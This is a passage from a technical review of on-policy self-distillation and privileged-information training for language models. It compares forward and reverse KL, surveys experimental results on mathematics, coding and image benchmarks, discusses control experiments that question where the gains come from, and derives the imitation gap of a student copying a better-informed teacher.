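If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −1.39, and if their probabilities are equal, it is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret the sum of these advantages over a response as a reward inferred from the demonstration. This interpretation assumes that the informed model behaves roughly like the best policy that stays close to the current one.

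In practice, forward KL has often worked better. Zhao and colleagues compared the options on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy started at 36.7%. With forward KL, it was 43.9% after 50 steps and 41.1% after 100, while with reverse KL it was 37.5% and then 35.0%. This result covers only one small model and one competition, but Shenfeld and colleagues also found forward KL best, although they derived their method with reverse KL.

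A likely reason is that reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student rarely produces. Suppose the student begins its reply to the fever-medicine question with "Give" 99.9% of the time and "How" (as in "How much does she weigh?") 0.1% of the time, while a teacher given a pharmacist's reply assigns each word 50%. For a token with student probability p and teacher probability q, the gradient on the student's score for that token is p − q under forward KL and p · (log(p/q) − KL) under reverse KL. If these are the only two words available, the push towards "How" is 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL. Song and Zheng make the similar point that reverse-KL updates that score only the token the student sampled can suppress a bad token without identifying a good replacement.

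Zhao and colleagues found that, with forward KL, differences over stylistic words that connect steps of reasoning could outweigh differences over mathematics. They therefore capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the loss, which prevented accuracy from collapsing during training.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, the fourth group (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for completing the task. The main versions differ as follows.

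| Version | What the teacher sees | Teacher's weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution | Frozen at the start of training | Forward KL |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Feedback on the attempt, and a correct answer by the student if there is one | A slow-moving average of the student's, or a blend with the initial weights | Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average |
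| Shenfeld and colleagues | An expert demonstration | A slow-moving average of the student's | Forward KL |
| Penaloza and colleagues, joint version | Actions a stronger model took | Shared with the student | Forward KL plus a task reward |

### Solutions and demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested the models on three competitions, two years of the AIME and the 2025 HMMT, and averaged the results of 12 attempts at each problem. The table gives mean accuracy across the three competitions, in percent.

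| Model size | Before training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain in accuracy over GRPO is large only for the smallest model. For the other two it is less than a point, and it depends on choosing the best checkpoint by test score, which inflates both methods' scores. Self-distillation has a clearer advantage in computation, since it used one response of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

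Training the models to imitate the same solutions directly made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason less at test time. When a teacher received the solutions as context, they could influence the student without the student learning to copy their text. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Imitation cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and left response length nearly unchanged.

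Shenfeld and colleagues mainly want to teach a model new things without erasing old ones. In one experiment, they taught a model from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it could not have seen in its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions about the articles fully correctly, compared with 80% after imitating question-and-answer pairs. A model that could look at the right article while answering scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and imitation 80%. They also taught one model three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, but with imitation, its performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next.

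Achieving these gains took about four times as much training time as imitation. The students also picked up phrases from the teacher such as "Based on the text...", even though they were given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss mostly fixed this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call the fix heuristic.

### Feedback on the student's own attempt

Unlike a worked solution, which exists before the student starts, feedback depends on what the student wrote. Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests as x* on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many responses. They used the same problems for training and validation and split only the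 unit tests, making a random half visible in training. The result is therefore better evidence of efficient learning on these problems than of skill on new ones.

Part of the gain comes from the feedback's content and part from grading each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single number per response, as in GRPO, the method still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

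The experiments also varied what the teacher was given. After 60 steps, students reached 39.9% accuracy when the teacher got only the test output, 42.6% when it got only a correct solution that the student had found, and 48.3% when it got both. Yet before training, the teacher with only the solution and the teacher with both were almost equally accurate when they wrote answers themselves, at 42.4% and 42.5%. A teacher's own accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a student will learn from it.

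For environments that return only a pass or a fail, Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher a successful response from the same group. Their method averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO remained ahead in some cases, including biology questions for the Qwen model. Self-distilled responses were less than a third as long on average and had far fewer pauses such as "Wait" and "Hmm". This can make responses more efficient or, as later work argues, remove useful doubt.

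*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to images. Its generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, which take the place of tokens. The loss is the squared difference between the student's next step and the teacher's. If the prompt is for two red cups and the generator draws three, a critic model describes the error and the system writes a revised prompt that specifies exactly two. Only the teacher sees the revised prompt. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, the score rose from 0.747 to 0.808.

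The critic in that experiment was a separate Qwen vision model with fixed weights, although Wu and colleagues present this as a model improving itself. With a stronger outside critic, GPT-5.6-Luna, the score reached 0.882. On the harder GenEval2, the Qwen critiques produced no gain at first (32.6 before and 32.4 after). The score rose to 35.1 when Wu and colleagues kept only the critiques whose revised prompts yielded an acceptable image. Scores fell by one to four points on prompts that the generator already handled well.

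One comparison measures how much of the benefit of a critique remains when the trained generator works without one. Letting the untrained generator revise its image after one critique raised its GenEval score by 0.078. Training with the filtered critiques raised the score without any critique by 0.069, almost 90% as much. On GenEval2, the gain from training was only about 30% of the gain from revision.

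### Records of a stronger model's actions

Companies often hide the reasoning of their most capable models and show only the actions, so other models can't be trained to imitate that reasoning in the usual way. Penaloza and colleagues use the actions as the privileged information, x*. They collected successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model than the one they trained, in trip planning and simulated customer service. They showed the teacher either the full tool calls, only the tool names, or a hint that the smaller model had written from the record of the run.

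An untrained teacher could not always use these records, and some of them lowered its score on the training tasks. Penaloza and colleagues therefore train teacher and student together, as one set of weights with two prompts:

J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student.

J_teacher rewards the teacher for completing tasks and subtracts a penalty, β · KL(teacher ‖ student), for behaving differently from the student. J_student trains the student on the teacher's responses, weighted by their reward, with the same penalty. Because the teacher writes the responses, this version is no longer on-policy. The penalty is meant to keep those responses close to what the student could produce itself.

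On 180 unseen trip-planning tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.6% before training and 27.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Imitating DeepSeek's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning gave 32.3%. Joint training gave between 40.7% and 44.1% depending on α, close to DeepSeek's own 45.0%. The best result came from α = 1, which never trains the student directly, so the student improves only through the weights it shares with the teacher. In retail customer service, the best score was 31.1%, compared with 29.1% for imitation of the full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. The best α varied, and with α = 1 the teacher sometimes learned to ignore x* altogether. An on-policy version with a reverse-KL penalty scored 37.5% on trip planning and 27.3% in retail.

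In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an outside model writes a reasoning trace, and a copy of the student that has read the trace grades the student's tokens. The outside model supplies only text, so the method works even with a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

### A teacher that is only better informed

The best argument for this approach is that the teacher needs to be better than the student only while it can see x*. Explaining a known answer is usually easier than finding one, so a model can grade work that it could not have produced unaided. This matters most for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

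The student can also outperform its initial teacher. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the teacher initially solved about 42% of the programming problems, and the student ended above 48% even when the teacher's weights never changed. This may be partly because the student keeps finding new correct solutions for the teacher to read. The best score rose to between 49% and 51% when the teacher's weights improved slowly alongside the student's, but reached only 36.1% when they followed the student's without restraint.

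*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) uses no outside solutions. The method shows the teacher the shortest correct response from each group, has it grade the opening of the longest wrong one, and adds the resulting loss to GRPO's. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6% on the competitions that Zhao and colleagues used, 0.8 points above self-distillation with worked solutions and 1.6 above GRPO. Worked solutions were still better overall for the smaller models, which may produce less reliable solutions of their own. The method also needs at least one correct response per group, so it cannot help with problems the model never solves.

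The argument assumes that the model can use what it reads well. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than imitation for a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues report a similar trend, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues, however, saw the largest gain on their smallest model. This may be because a weak model can use a worked solution more easily than an error message, but the studies also differ in their tasks and baselines, so it remains unclear how the benefit changes with size.

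Another drawback of worked solutions, identified in *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026), is that the target at every position depends on a single reference, even when a problem has several good solutions. It is also unclear how much of the gains comes from the reference's content. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and other work examine this by emptying the reference or swapping it for another.

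### On-policy distillation in large models

Several developers of large models report using on-policy distillation, but with separately trained teachers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then used reverse KL to train one student to match them on the student's own responses. *MOPD* (2026) describes the same approach for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven teachers and switching off task rewards during distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes this way of merging specialists as increasingly common among frontier developers.

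Additional training gives these teachers more knowledge, and they need no extra information in their prompts. Their success is evidence that token-by-token grading of a student's own responses works at large scale, but not that a model can teach itself by reading x*. The students in the four original self-distillation studies had at most 14 billion parameters.

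## The view that the gains have other causes

A student that trains with privileged information (x*) often does better than one that trains without it, but x* is rarely the only difference between them. Adding x* can also bring extra parameters, more settings to tune, a second term in the loss, a longer prompt, or a teacher that runs in a different mode. Any one of these could improve the student. Sceptics test for this by replacing x* with something uninformative, such as a constant, random numbers or the solution to a different problem, and keeping the rest of the method the same. If the gain remains, the content of x* did not produce it.

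### One number per example

The earliest doubts concern SVM+, Vapnik's original method. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, compared it with the weighted SVM, which minimises

½‖w‖² + Σ c_i ξ_i

under the ordinary SVM's constraints. The weight c_i sets how costly it is to miss example i, and so how far that example can pull the boundary.

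They proved that for every SVM+ solution there is a set of weights with which a weighted SVM finds the same classifier without using x*, apart from possible differences in the constant b. They confirmed this on the handwritten fives and eights, using the original descriptions of the digits as x*. SVM+ therefore reduces whatever a teacher writes about an example to a single number, the amount that example should count. The reason "It doses by weight" could change how much a comparison counts, but it could not direct the learner to dosing.

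However, SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. In any SVM+ solution, the average slack weighted by c_i is at least as large as the plain average, so hard examples count for more than easy ones. Lapin and colleagues give a counterexample with three points at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, labelled +, − and +, with weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM misclassifies the third point, with a slack of 4. The weighted average slack is 0.67 and the plain average is 1.33, so SVM+ cannot produce this solution with any choice of x*. This restriction is awkward for noisy preference data, where a developer may want an evaluator's accidental click to count for less.

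x* is still useful, since Lapin and colleagues needed it to calculate the weights that reproduced SVM+. When they instead learned the weights from a large validation set, the weighted SVM beat SVM+, but few projects have that much spare labelled data. The researchers also asked three people to rate how clearly each of the 100 training digits was a five or an eight. The ratings helped on small training sets but helped less on larger ones. After the researchers enlarged the training set ninefold by shifting every digit one pixel in each of eight directions, the ratings worked about as well as SVM+ with the prose descriptions. A simple confidence score may therefore capture much of what SVM+ gets from the prose descriptions.

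Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014), in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, went further and used random features as x*, with the same results. Random features can identify the hard examples only by luck. But SVM+ still solves a different optimisation problem from an ordinary SVM and has two more settings to tune, and tuning alone can improve a classifier. A gain over an ordinary SVM is therefore weak evidence that x* helped, and SVM+ with random features is a better baseline.

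### More data, more training, or a constant

Provodin and colleagues extended these doubts to neural networks in the 2025 journal version of their paper. They examined generalized distillation and the two-headed network in which only one head receives x*, and argued that existing theory gives little reason to expect either to transfer knowledge.

One way to test other explanations for the gains is to vary the amount of data. On simulated data like that of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a distilled student reached an accuracy of 0.95 with 200 examples, compared with 0.87 for a student without a teacher. With 2,000 examples the two were equally accurate, so more labelled examples could have replaced what the teacher provided.

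Another control is to train the ordinary model for longer. Researchers often compare two models after the same number of training steps, and a model with an extra source of targets may improve sooner. If the ordinary model catches up with more training, the original gap reflected a difference in learning speed. Provodin and colleagues found gaps that closed with longer training.

They also replaced x* with a constant, which keeps the extra layers and the extra loss but removes the information. If the network does as well with the constant as with the real x*, the improvement comes from the changed design. On four real datasets, they found no gain from x*. Four datasets are too few to establish that privileged information never helps, but the results suggest that a developer who adds it to an ordinary prediction problem should expect little gain.

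### The teacher's other advantage

On-policy self-distillation raises the same problem. Most of these experiments use Qwen3 models, which have an optional thinking mode that makes them write a long reasoning trace before answering. With the mode off, they answer directly, though they may still show some steps. Zhao and colleagues' original recipe turns thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. The teacher only scores the student's tokens, but the setting changes the probabilities it assigns to them. The teacher therefore has two advantages over the student, the worked solution and the thinking mode, and a comparison with the untrained model cannot separate their effects.

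Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, split the teacher's supervision into two parts. Let T be the probability that the teacher gives a token when it sees the reference, N the probability it gives without the reference, and S the student's probability. Then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

The first bracket is the effect of the reference. They call the second the recovery part because it pulls the student towards behaviour that the base model already has. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10%, and the teacher gives it 30% without the reference and 36% with it. The total difference in natural-log probability is 1.28, of which the reference contributes 0.18 and recovery 1.10.

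They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 mathematics problems or 10,000 science problems, and tested every student with thinking off. When the teacher's thinking is also off, the recovery part starts at zero, because a teacher without the reference would be identical to the student. Removing the reference would therefore not be useful, so they replaced it with the worked solution to a different problem, which they still labeled in the teacher's prompt as the solution to the current one. The table gives average accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, with four tests for each kind of training data.

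| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off, correct reference | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off, mismatched reference | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on, correct reference | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on, no reference | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The mismatched reference raised the mathematics average by eight points, and on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 it beat the correct solution by about 12 points. If students improved by learning what was in each solution, the mismatch should have ruined the result. With thinking on, removing the reference made almost no difference.

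The gains over the untrained model are less certain than the differences between students. Shrestha and Tessier trained each student only once. They also tested the students of thinking-off teachers with a setting that discourages repeated text, but tested the untrained model without it. Some of the rise from 35.6 to 59.5 may come from that setting. The setting cannot explain why the mismatched-reference student scored higher than the correct-reference student, because both were tested with it.

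Across the three competitions in the mathematics tests, the untrained model averages 19% with thinking off and 62.5% with thinking on. The second figure is higher than any trained student reached with thinking off. Much of what training achieved was therefore available without training, by turning thinking on. When Shrestha and Tessier turned thinking on for the students of thinking-on teachers, those students averaged about 64.4%, whether or not the teacher had seen the reference.

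The reference changed the teacher's predictions and, by one measure, accounted for 46% of the teacher's initial signal on mathematics and 39% on science. The students, however, moved more in the direction of the recovery part. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.60 for recovery on mathematics and 0.78 on science, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for the reference. Directions computed from a different problem's context gave nearly the same similarities, so Shrestha and Tessier conclude that this alignment does not prove recovery caused the gains and reveals little about what a student learned from any particular solution.

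### Which contexts make a useful teacher

Some students improved even when both models had thinking off, so the thinking mode cannot explain their gains. Ichihara and colleagues looked for an explanation in the extra text itself by varying what a 4-billion-parameter teacher saw, with thinking off in both models. Unlike Shrestha and Tessier, they told the teacher that the example came from a different problem and was not a hint. The averages below are percentages across the same three competitions.

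| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The correct final answer | 15.3 |
| The correct worked solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems, varying | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5 |
| The same solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| The same solution, correct but wordier | 26.0 |
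| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

Repeating a single algebra solution throughout training worked at least as well as using a different solution each time, so the teacher did not need variety. It did not need a correct example either. The choice of text still mattered, since the 1 + 1 example and the physics solutions left students worse than the untrained model. The physics result is hard to interpret because those students also formatted their answers less reliably. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical solution makes the teacher work in a way that is useful to copy, whichever problem the solution is for.

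The 0.8% is the strangest figure in the table, because a teacher with the same weights, mode and information as its student should have almost nothing to teach, and training should leave the student roughly unchanged. The collapse suggests that something else in the procedure can do severe damage, and that a suitable context prevents it. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences, such as the one between the correct and the corrupted solution, mean little, but differences of ten points or more are harder to dismiss.

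In Shrestha and Tessier's experiments, the form of the reference also mattered more than whether it belonged to the problem. On AIME 2024, students scored 61.1% when a teacher with thinking turned off saw the standard solution, 66.7% when it saw only the final answer, and 31.1% when it saw an abstract hint of three to five bullet points about the method. A full solution to a different problem was far more useful than this hint, even though the hint was written for the problem at hand.

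### Following a solution from teacher to student

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, looked for where the benefit of giving the teacher a solution disappears. For the solution to improve the student, the teacher must be able to use it (Source), the teacher's token probabilities must favour better reasoning (Encoding), the student must learn from those probabilities (Transmission), and the student must apply what it learned when working alone (Expression). They checked each stage on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

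At the Source stage, the researchers chose competition problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts and asked the teacher to solve them.

| Model size | Problem only | With another problem's solution | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

Here only the correct solution helped, the reverse of the result for training students. It also raised the rate at which the teacher recovered from a student's attempt that had already gone wrong, by 22.5 to 26 points. The teacher often relied heavily on the solution's text, since a third of its newly correct answers on the hard problems closely reproduced it.

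A teacher can recover from a student's mistake without noticing it, by abandoning the student's reasoning and following the solution. To test whether the teacher notices mistakes, Qiu and Agarwal showed it 200 pairs of partial attempts per model size, one cut off before an error and the other after it, and asked whether each was correct so far. Even with the solution, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. It judged both attempts in a pair correctly in 6.5% to 13% of cases, no reliable improvement on its performance without the solution. Responses without a readable verdict counted as wrong, which lowers these figures somewhat. The task also requires an explicit judgment, whereas a teacher in self-distillation only supplies probabilities, which could be sensitive to an error that the model fails to report.

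The Encoding tests examined the probabilities directly. If the probabilities reflected correctness, the teacher and student should disagree more on wrong responses than on right ones. In most settings, the amount of disagreement distinguished wrong responses from right ones barely better than chance. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four short continuations from a point just before an error. Picking the continuation that the informed teacher favoured most, relative to the student, improved the final success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model and made no reliable difference for the others.

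Transmission reports three training runs per condition, in which students with thinking turned off learned from a teacher with thinking turned on. After 100 updates, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers also saw the solution by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. The 1.4-point difference could be chance. After 20 updates, the students whose teachers saw the solution had been ahead by one to two points, so the comparison depends on when training stops.

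In the Expression test, the teacher used the solution to correct errors in failed attempts, and students trained on the corrections that led to correct, self-contained answers. The students became better at predicting held-out corrections but no better at recovering from errors on their own. The recovery result is weak evidence, because the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of the 20 to 25 held-out questions and had little room to improve. When corrections replaced all of the usual training, accuracy on competition problems fell by 7.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 at 8 billion.

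### Reasoning arbitrage

Qiu and Agarwal suggest that the large gains come from the teacher's thinking mode, a pattern they call reasoning arbitrage. A model with thinking on has abilities that it seldom shows with thinking off, and self-distillation transfers some of them to the non-thinking mode. On this account, the worked solution contributes little to the transfer.

The pattern of gains across modes supports this reading. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the largest lasting gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off in both training and testing. When teacher, student and test all used the same mode, ordinary self-distillation produced no lasting gain, even though the teacher had the solution. If the solution were the source of the improvement, it should have helped in that case too.

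Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* when they trained students with thinking off and tested them with thinking on. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.8 points when its teacher had thinking on but no reference. The largest gains were on problems the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues think training direct answers also improves long reasoning because both modes use the same weights.

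When the students instead thought at length during training, with the same problems, references and test, their test scores fell rather than rose. This happened both for Qwen and for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family. Thinking at length may not be the whole cause, because the change also made the responses longer, and the training loss covered only their opening. Still, the same reference solution can accompany an improvement or a decline, depending on the student's attempts.

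Arbitrage cannot explain Shrestha and Tessier's results with thinking-off teachers, or why Ichihara and colleagues' students at 4 and 8 billion parameters improved when both teacher and student had thinking off. These results may differ from Qiu and Agarwal's because training stopped at a different point. Shrestha and Tessier selected checkpoints by test performance and used step 50 for the students of thinking-off teachers, and Ichihara and colleagues saw their students deteriorate with longer training. Qiu and Agarwal also report a result that is hard to reconcile with their own explanation. They repeatedly trained models on a small set of problems that the models had failed to solve in 16 attempts with thinking off. Afterwards, the students still solved only 3% to 7% of these problems with thinking off, compared with 62% to 78% with thinking on. If self-distillation moves ability between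 the modes, it moved very little here, although these runs lasted no more than about 30 updates.

### Whether the token scores measure progress

A teacher's preference for a token reflects how the extra context changed the model's predictions, but a student needs a signal of whether choosing the token makes success more likely. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested whether the two are correlated. For each response, an outside model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

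With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a correct response had a 50.5% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. One possible reason was that each response was scored using an explanation that described that same response, so the score measured agreement with the description. Using explanations written about a different response to the same problem did not consistently help. Training with outcome rewards alone reached 64.2%, but five ways of adding the token scores reached only 24.2% to 33.9%.

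The same kind of test gave very different results in biology. There the teacher had access to the correct answer, correct responses scored higher than incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's held-out accuracy improved by 26.8% to 28%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking that scores separate correct from incorrect responses before training on them.

They call this separation a necessary condition, whereas Qiu and Agarwal call it only a coarse diagnostic. Nguyen and colleagues' own mathematics favours the weaker claim. They show that a score d gives proper credit to token v at point s in a response if

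d(s, v) = ω₀(s) + ω₁(s) · Q(s, v), with ω₁(s) > 0,

where Q is the expected reward after choosing v. The offset ω₀ can differ at every point. It has no effect on the choice between tokens at that point, but it does affect the average over a whole response. A score could therefore be right about every choice and still rank responses badly. Failing the test is a warning, and the training results are the better evidence that these particular scores did harm.

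### What the controls leave open

Provodin and colleagues' simulation can also support Vapnik and Izmailov, who promised only that a student with privileged information would need fewer examples. A student that reaches 0.95 with 200 examples fits that prediction, even if an ordinary student catches up by 2,000. Needing fewer examples matters when each label takes an expert's time, as careful judgments of medical or ethical advice do. The constant and random-feature controls are harder to answer, because the gain remains after the privileged information is removed.

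The correct reference sometimes helps. It raised the accuracy of Shrestha and Tessier's 4-billion-parameter model, trained by a teacher with thinking turned on, from 41.9% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 48.3% on AIME 2025 and from 24.4% to 34.2% on HMMT 2025. It gave no such advantage when the same model trained on science problems. Zhang and colleagues compared six forms of reference that all ended in the same answer. For Qwen, training with a polished solution scored 1.3 points higher than training with no reference, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six forms. For SmolLM3, a full reasoning trace added two points midway through training, but the same students were 10.6 points worse when they had to answer directly.

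Better use of the solution may also produce a clearer benefit. Qiu and Agarwal tested a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Both models had thinking mode on, so the teacher would have had nothing to teach without the solution. After 100 updates, students scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while ordinary self-distillation left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below. In a separate comparison on OLMo-3-7B-Think, changing only the targets in this way raised accuracy from 52.4% to 58.5%, while the untrained model scored 55.8%. The solution evidently contained useful information that the standard method failed to convey to the student.

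These audits are also limited to mathematics, science and a little coding, mostly on Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model tested has 20 billion. A competition problem determines its own answer, and a model trained on a lot of mathematics can often find that answer unaided, so a worked solution may add little. But Shenfeld and colleagues taught their model facts about recent disasters, which neither a thinking mode nor the general style of a reference could have supplied. Evaluators' reasons and written principles may be closer to this case, since they can specify what people want when the question alone does not.

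The mismatched-reference control is also harder to interpret when x* is a reason for a verdict. Swapping references removes what is specific to each problem but keeps what the references have in common. In mathematics, they share a way of writing solutions, which is not what the developer meant to teach. In the dose data, nearly every reason amounts to "it doses by weight", and the reward model should learn that shared standard. Swapping the reasons between comparisons would barely change the training data, so equal results would not mean that the reasons were useless. A more informative test would be to replace them with reasons that cite a different standard, such as politeness, and check whether the model still learns to score answers by their dosing.

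## The view that a better-informed teacher sets an example the student cannot follow

The mismatched-reference experiments suggest that the specific content of x* often has little effect on the student. Other researchers worry about cases in which its effect is harmful. The imitation gap is the shortfall of a student that copies a teacher acting on facts the student cannot see. The size of this gap follows from the loss that distillation minimises.

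### Averaging over informed teachers

Suppose the teacher sees the input x and the privileged information z, and gives action a the probability q_z(a). The action can be a whole reply or a single token. The student sees only x and gives the action the probability π(a). Several values of z may be compatible with the same x, and the student has to use one π for all of them. Let q̄(a) be the average of q_z(a) over those values, with each weighted by how often it occurs with x. Under forward KL, the expected loss splits into two parts:

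E_z KL(q_z ‖ π) = E_z KL(q_z ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ π).

This follows from writing log(q_z/π) as log(q_z/q̄) + log(q̄/π) and averaging over z. The second term is zero when π equals q̄, so the student does best by reproducing the average teacher. The first term does not contain π, so training cannot reduce it. It is the mutual information between the teacher's action and z, given x, which measures how much an observer who knows x could learn about z by watching the teacher act. The condition in *RAIL* for no imitation gap corresponds to zero mutual information.

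Reverse KL leads to a different compromise:

E_z KL(π ‖ q_z) = KL(π ‖ g) − log C, where g(a) = exp(E_z[log q_z(a)]) / C

and C makes the probabilities sum to 1. The student now learns g, a normalised geometric mean of the informed teachers. A geometric mean is small if any of its members is very small, so g favours actions that none of the teachers rules out.

Suppose someone asks how much fever medicine to give without saying whether the patient is a child or an adult, and the two are equally likely. The teacher can see the patient's record, so it gives a probability of 0.98 to the right dose, 0.01 to the other dose and 0.01 to asking for the patient's weight.

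| Reply | Teacher, child's record | Teacher, adult's record | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.476 |
| Adult's dose | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.495 | 0.476 |
| Ask for the weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.048 |

Both students mostly guess. The forward-KL student's remaining loss is 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a hidden fact with two equally likely values, because the teacher's reply almost always reveals which record it saw.

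The reverse-KL result is sensitive to how little probability the teacher gives the wrong dose. If that probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ideal reverse-KL student would ask a third of the time, while the forward-KL student would still ask 1% of the time. Training may never reach that solution, because reverse KL provides only a weak training signal for replies that the student rarely writes.

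Suppose the right dose is worth 1, the wrong dose −4, and asking 0.8, since it leads to the right dose after a short delay. The teacher averages 0.95. Guessing between the doses averages −1.5, so the forward-KL student averages −1.48. A student that always asked would average 0.8. Asking would beat guessing even if a wrong dose did no harm and were worth 0.

Reinforcement learning on these outcomes would make the student ask more often, provided that it already asks often enough for training to encounter it. For the forward-KL student, asking earns 2.28 more than the student's average, while giving either dose earns slightly less than that average. Distillation cannot make this correction, because the teacher has no reason to ask for what it can already see.

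*PAST* (2026) proves with an artificial task that a teacher that always succeeds may still have nothing to teach. A response is a string of zeros and ones, and a checker accepts it only if all the digits match. The student chooses digits at random, so with ten digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and, at every position, predicts that attempt's last digit. If the teacher wrote the response itself, it would repeat that digit and always succeed. But the student's earlier digits don't reveal its last one, so on average the teacher's predictions are split evenly between zero and one, just like the student's choices. Training on them with forward KL therefore leaves the student unchanged.

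### From simulated worlds to worked solutions

This problem first became prominent in research on robots and games. A simulator can give a teacher the full map of a building, while the student has to navigate by camera. In 2020, Weihs and colleagues used a game in which one of several doors hides a prize and the others carry a penalty, and only the teacher knows which is which. Another door is safe and opens with a code that the student could find by trial and error. The teacher never uses the safe door, so a student that copies the teacher guesses among the risky ones. The researchers' method puts more weight on reward and less on imitation in situations where the student can't reproduce the teacher's choices from its own view.

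A worked mathematics solution is also hidden information, though less obviously, because a student could in principle work out the answer from the problem. A student halfway through a hard problem hasn't done so yet, so in practice the answer is as hidden as a patient's weight. A student who lacks the weight can ask for it, and one who lacks the answer can check a step, try another approach or express doubt. A teacher that can read the solution doesn't need to do any of these.

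### Shorter answers with less doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a solution changes the way a model reasons. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and a half of the time. They counted the model's uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

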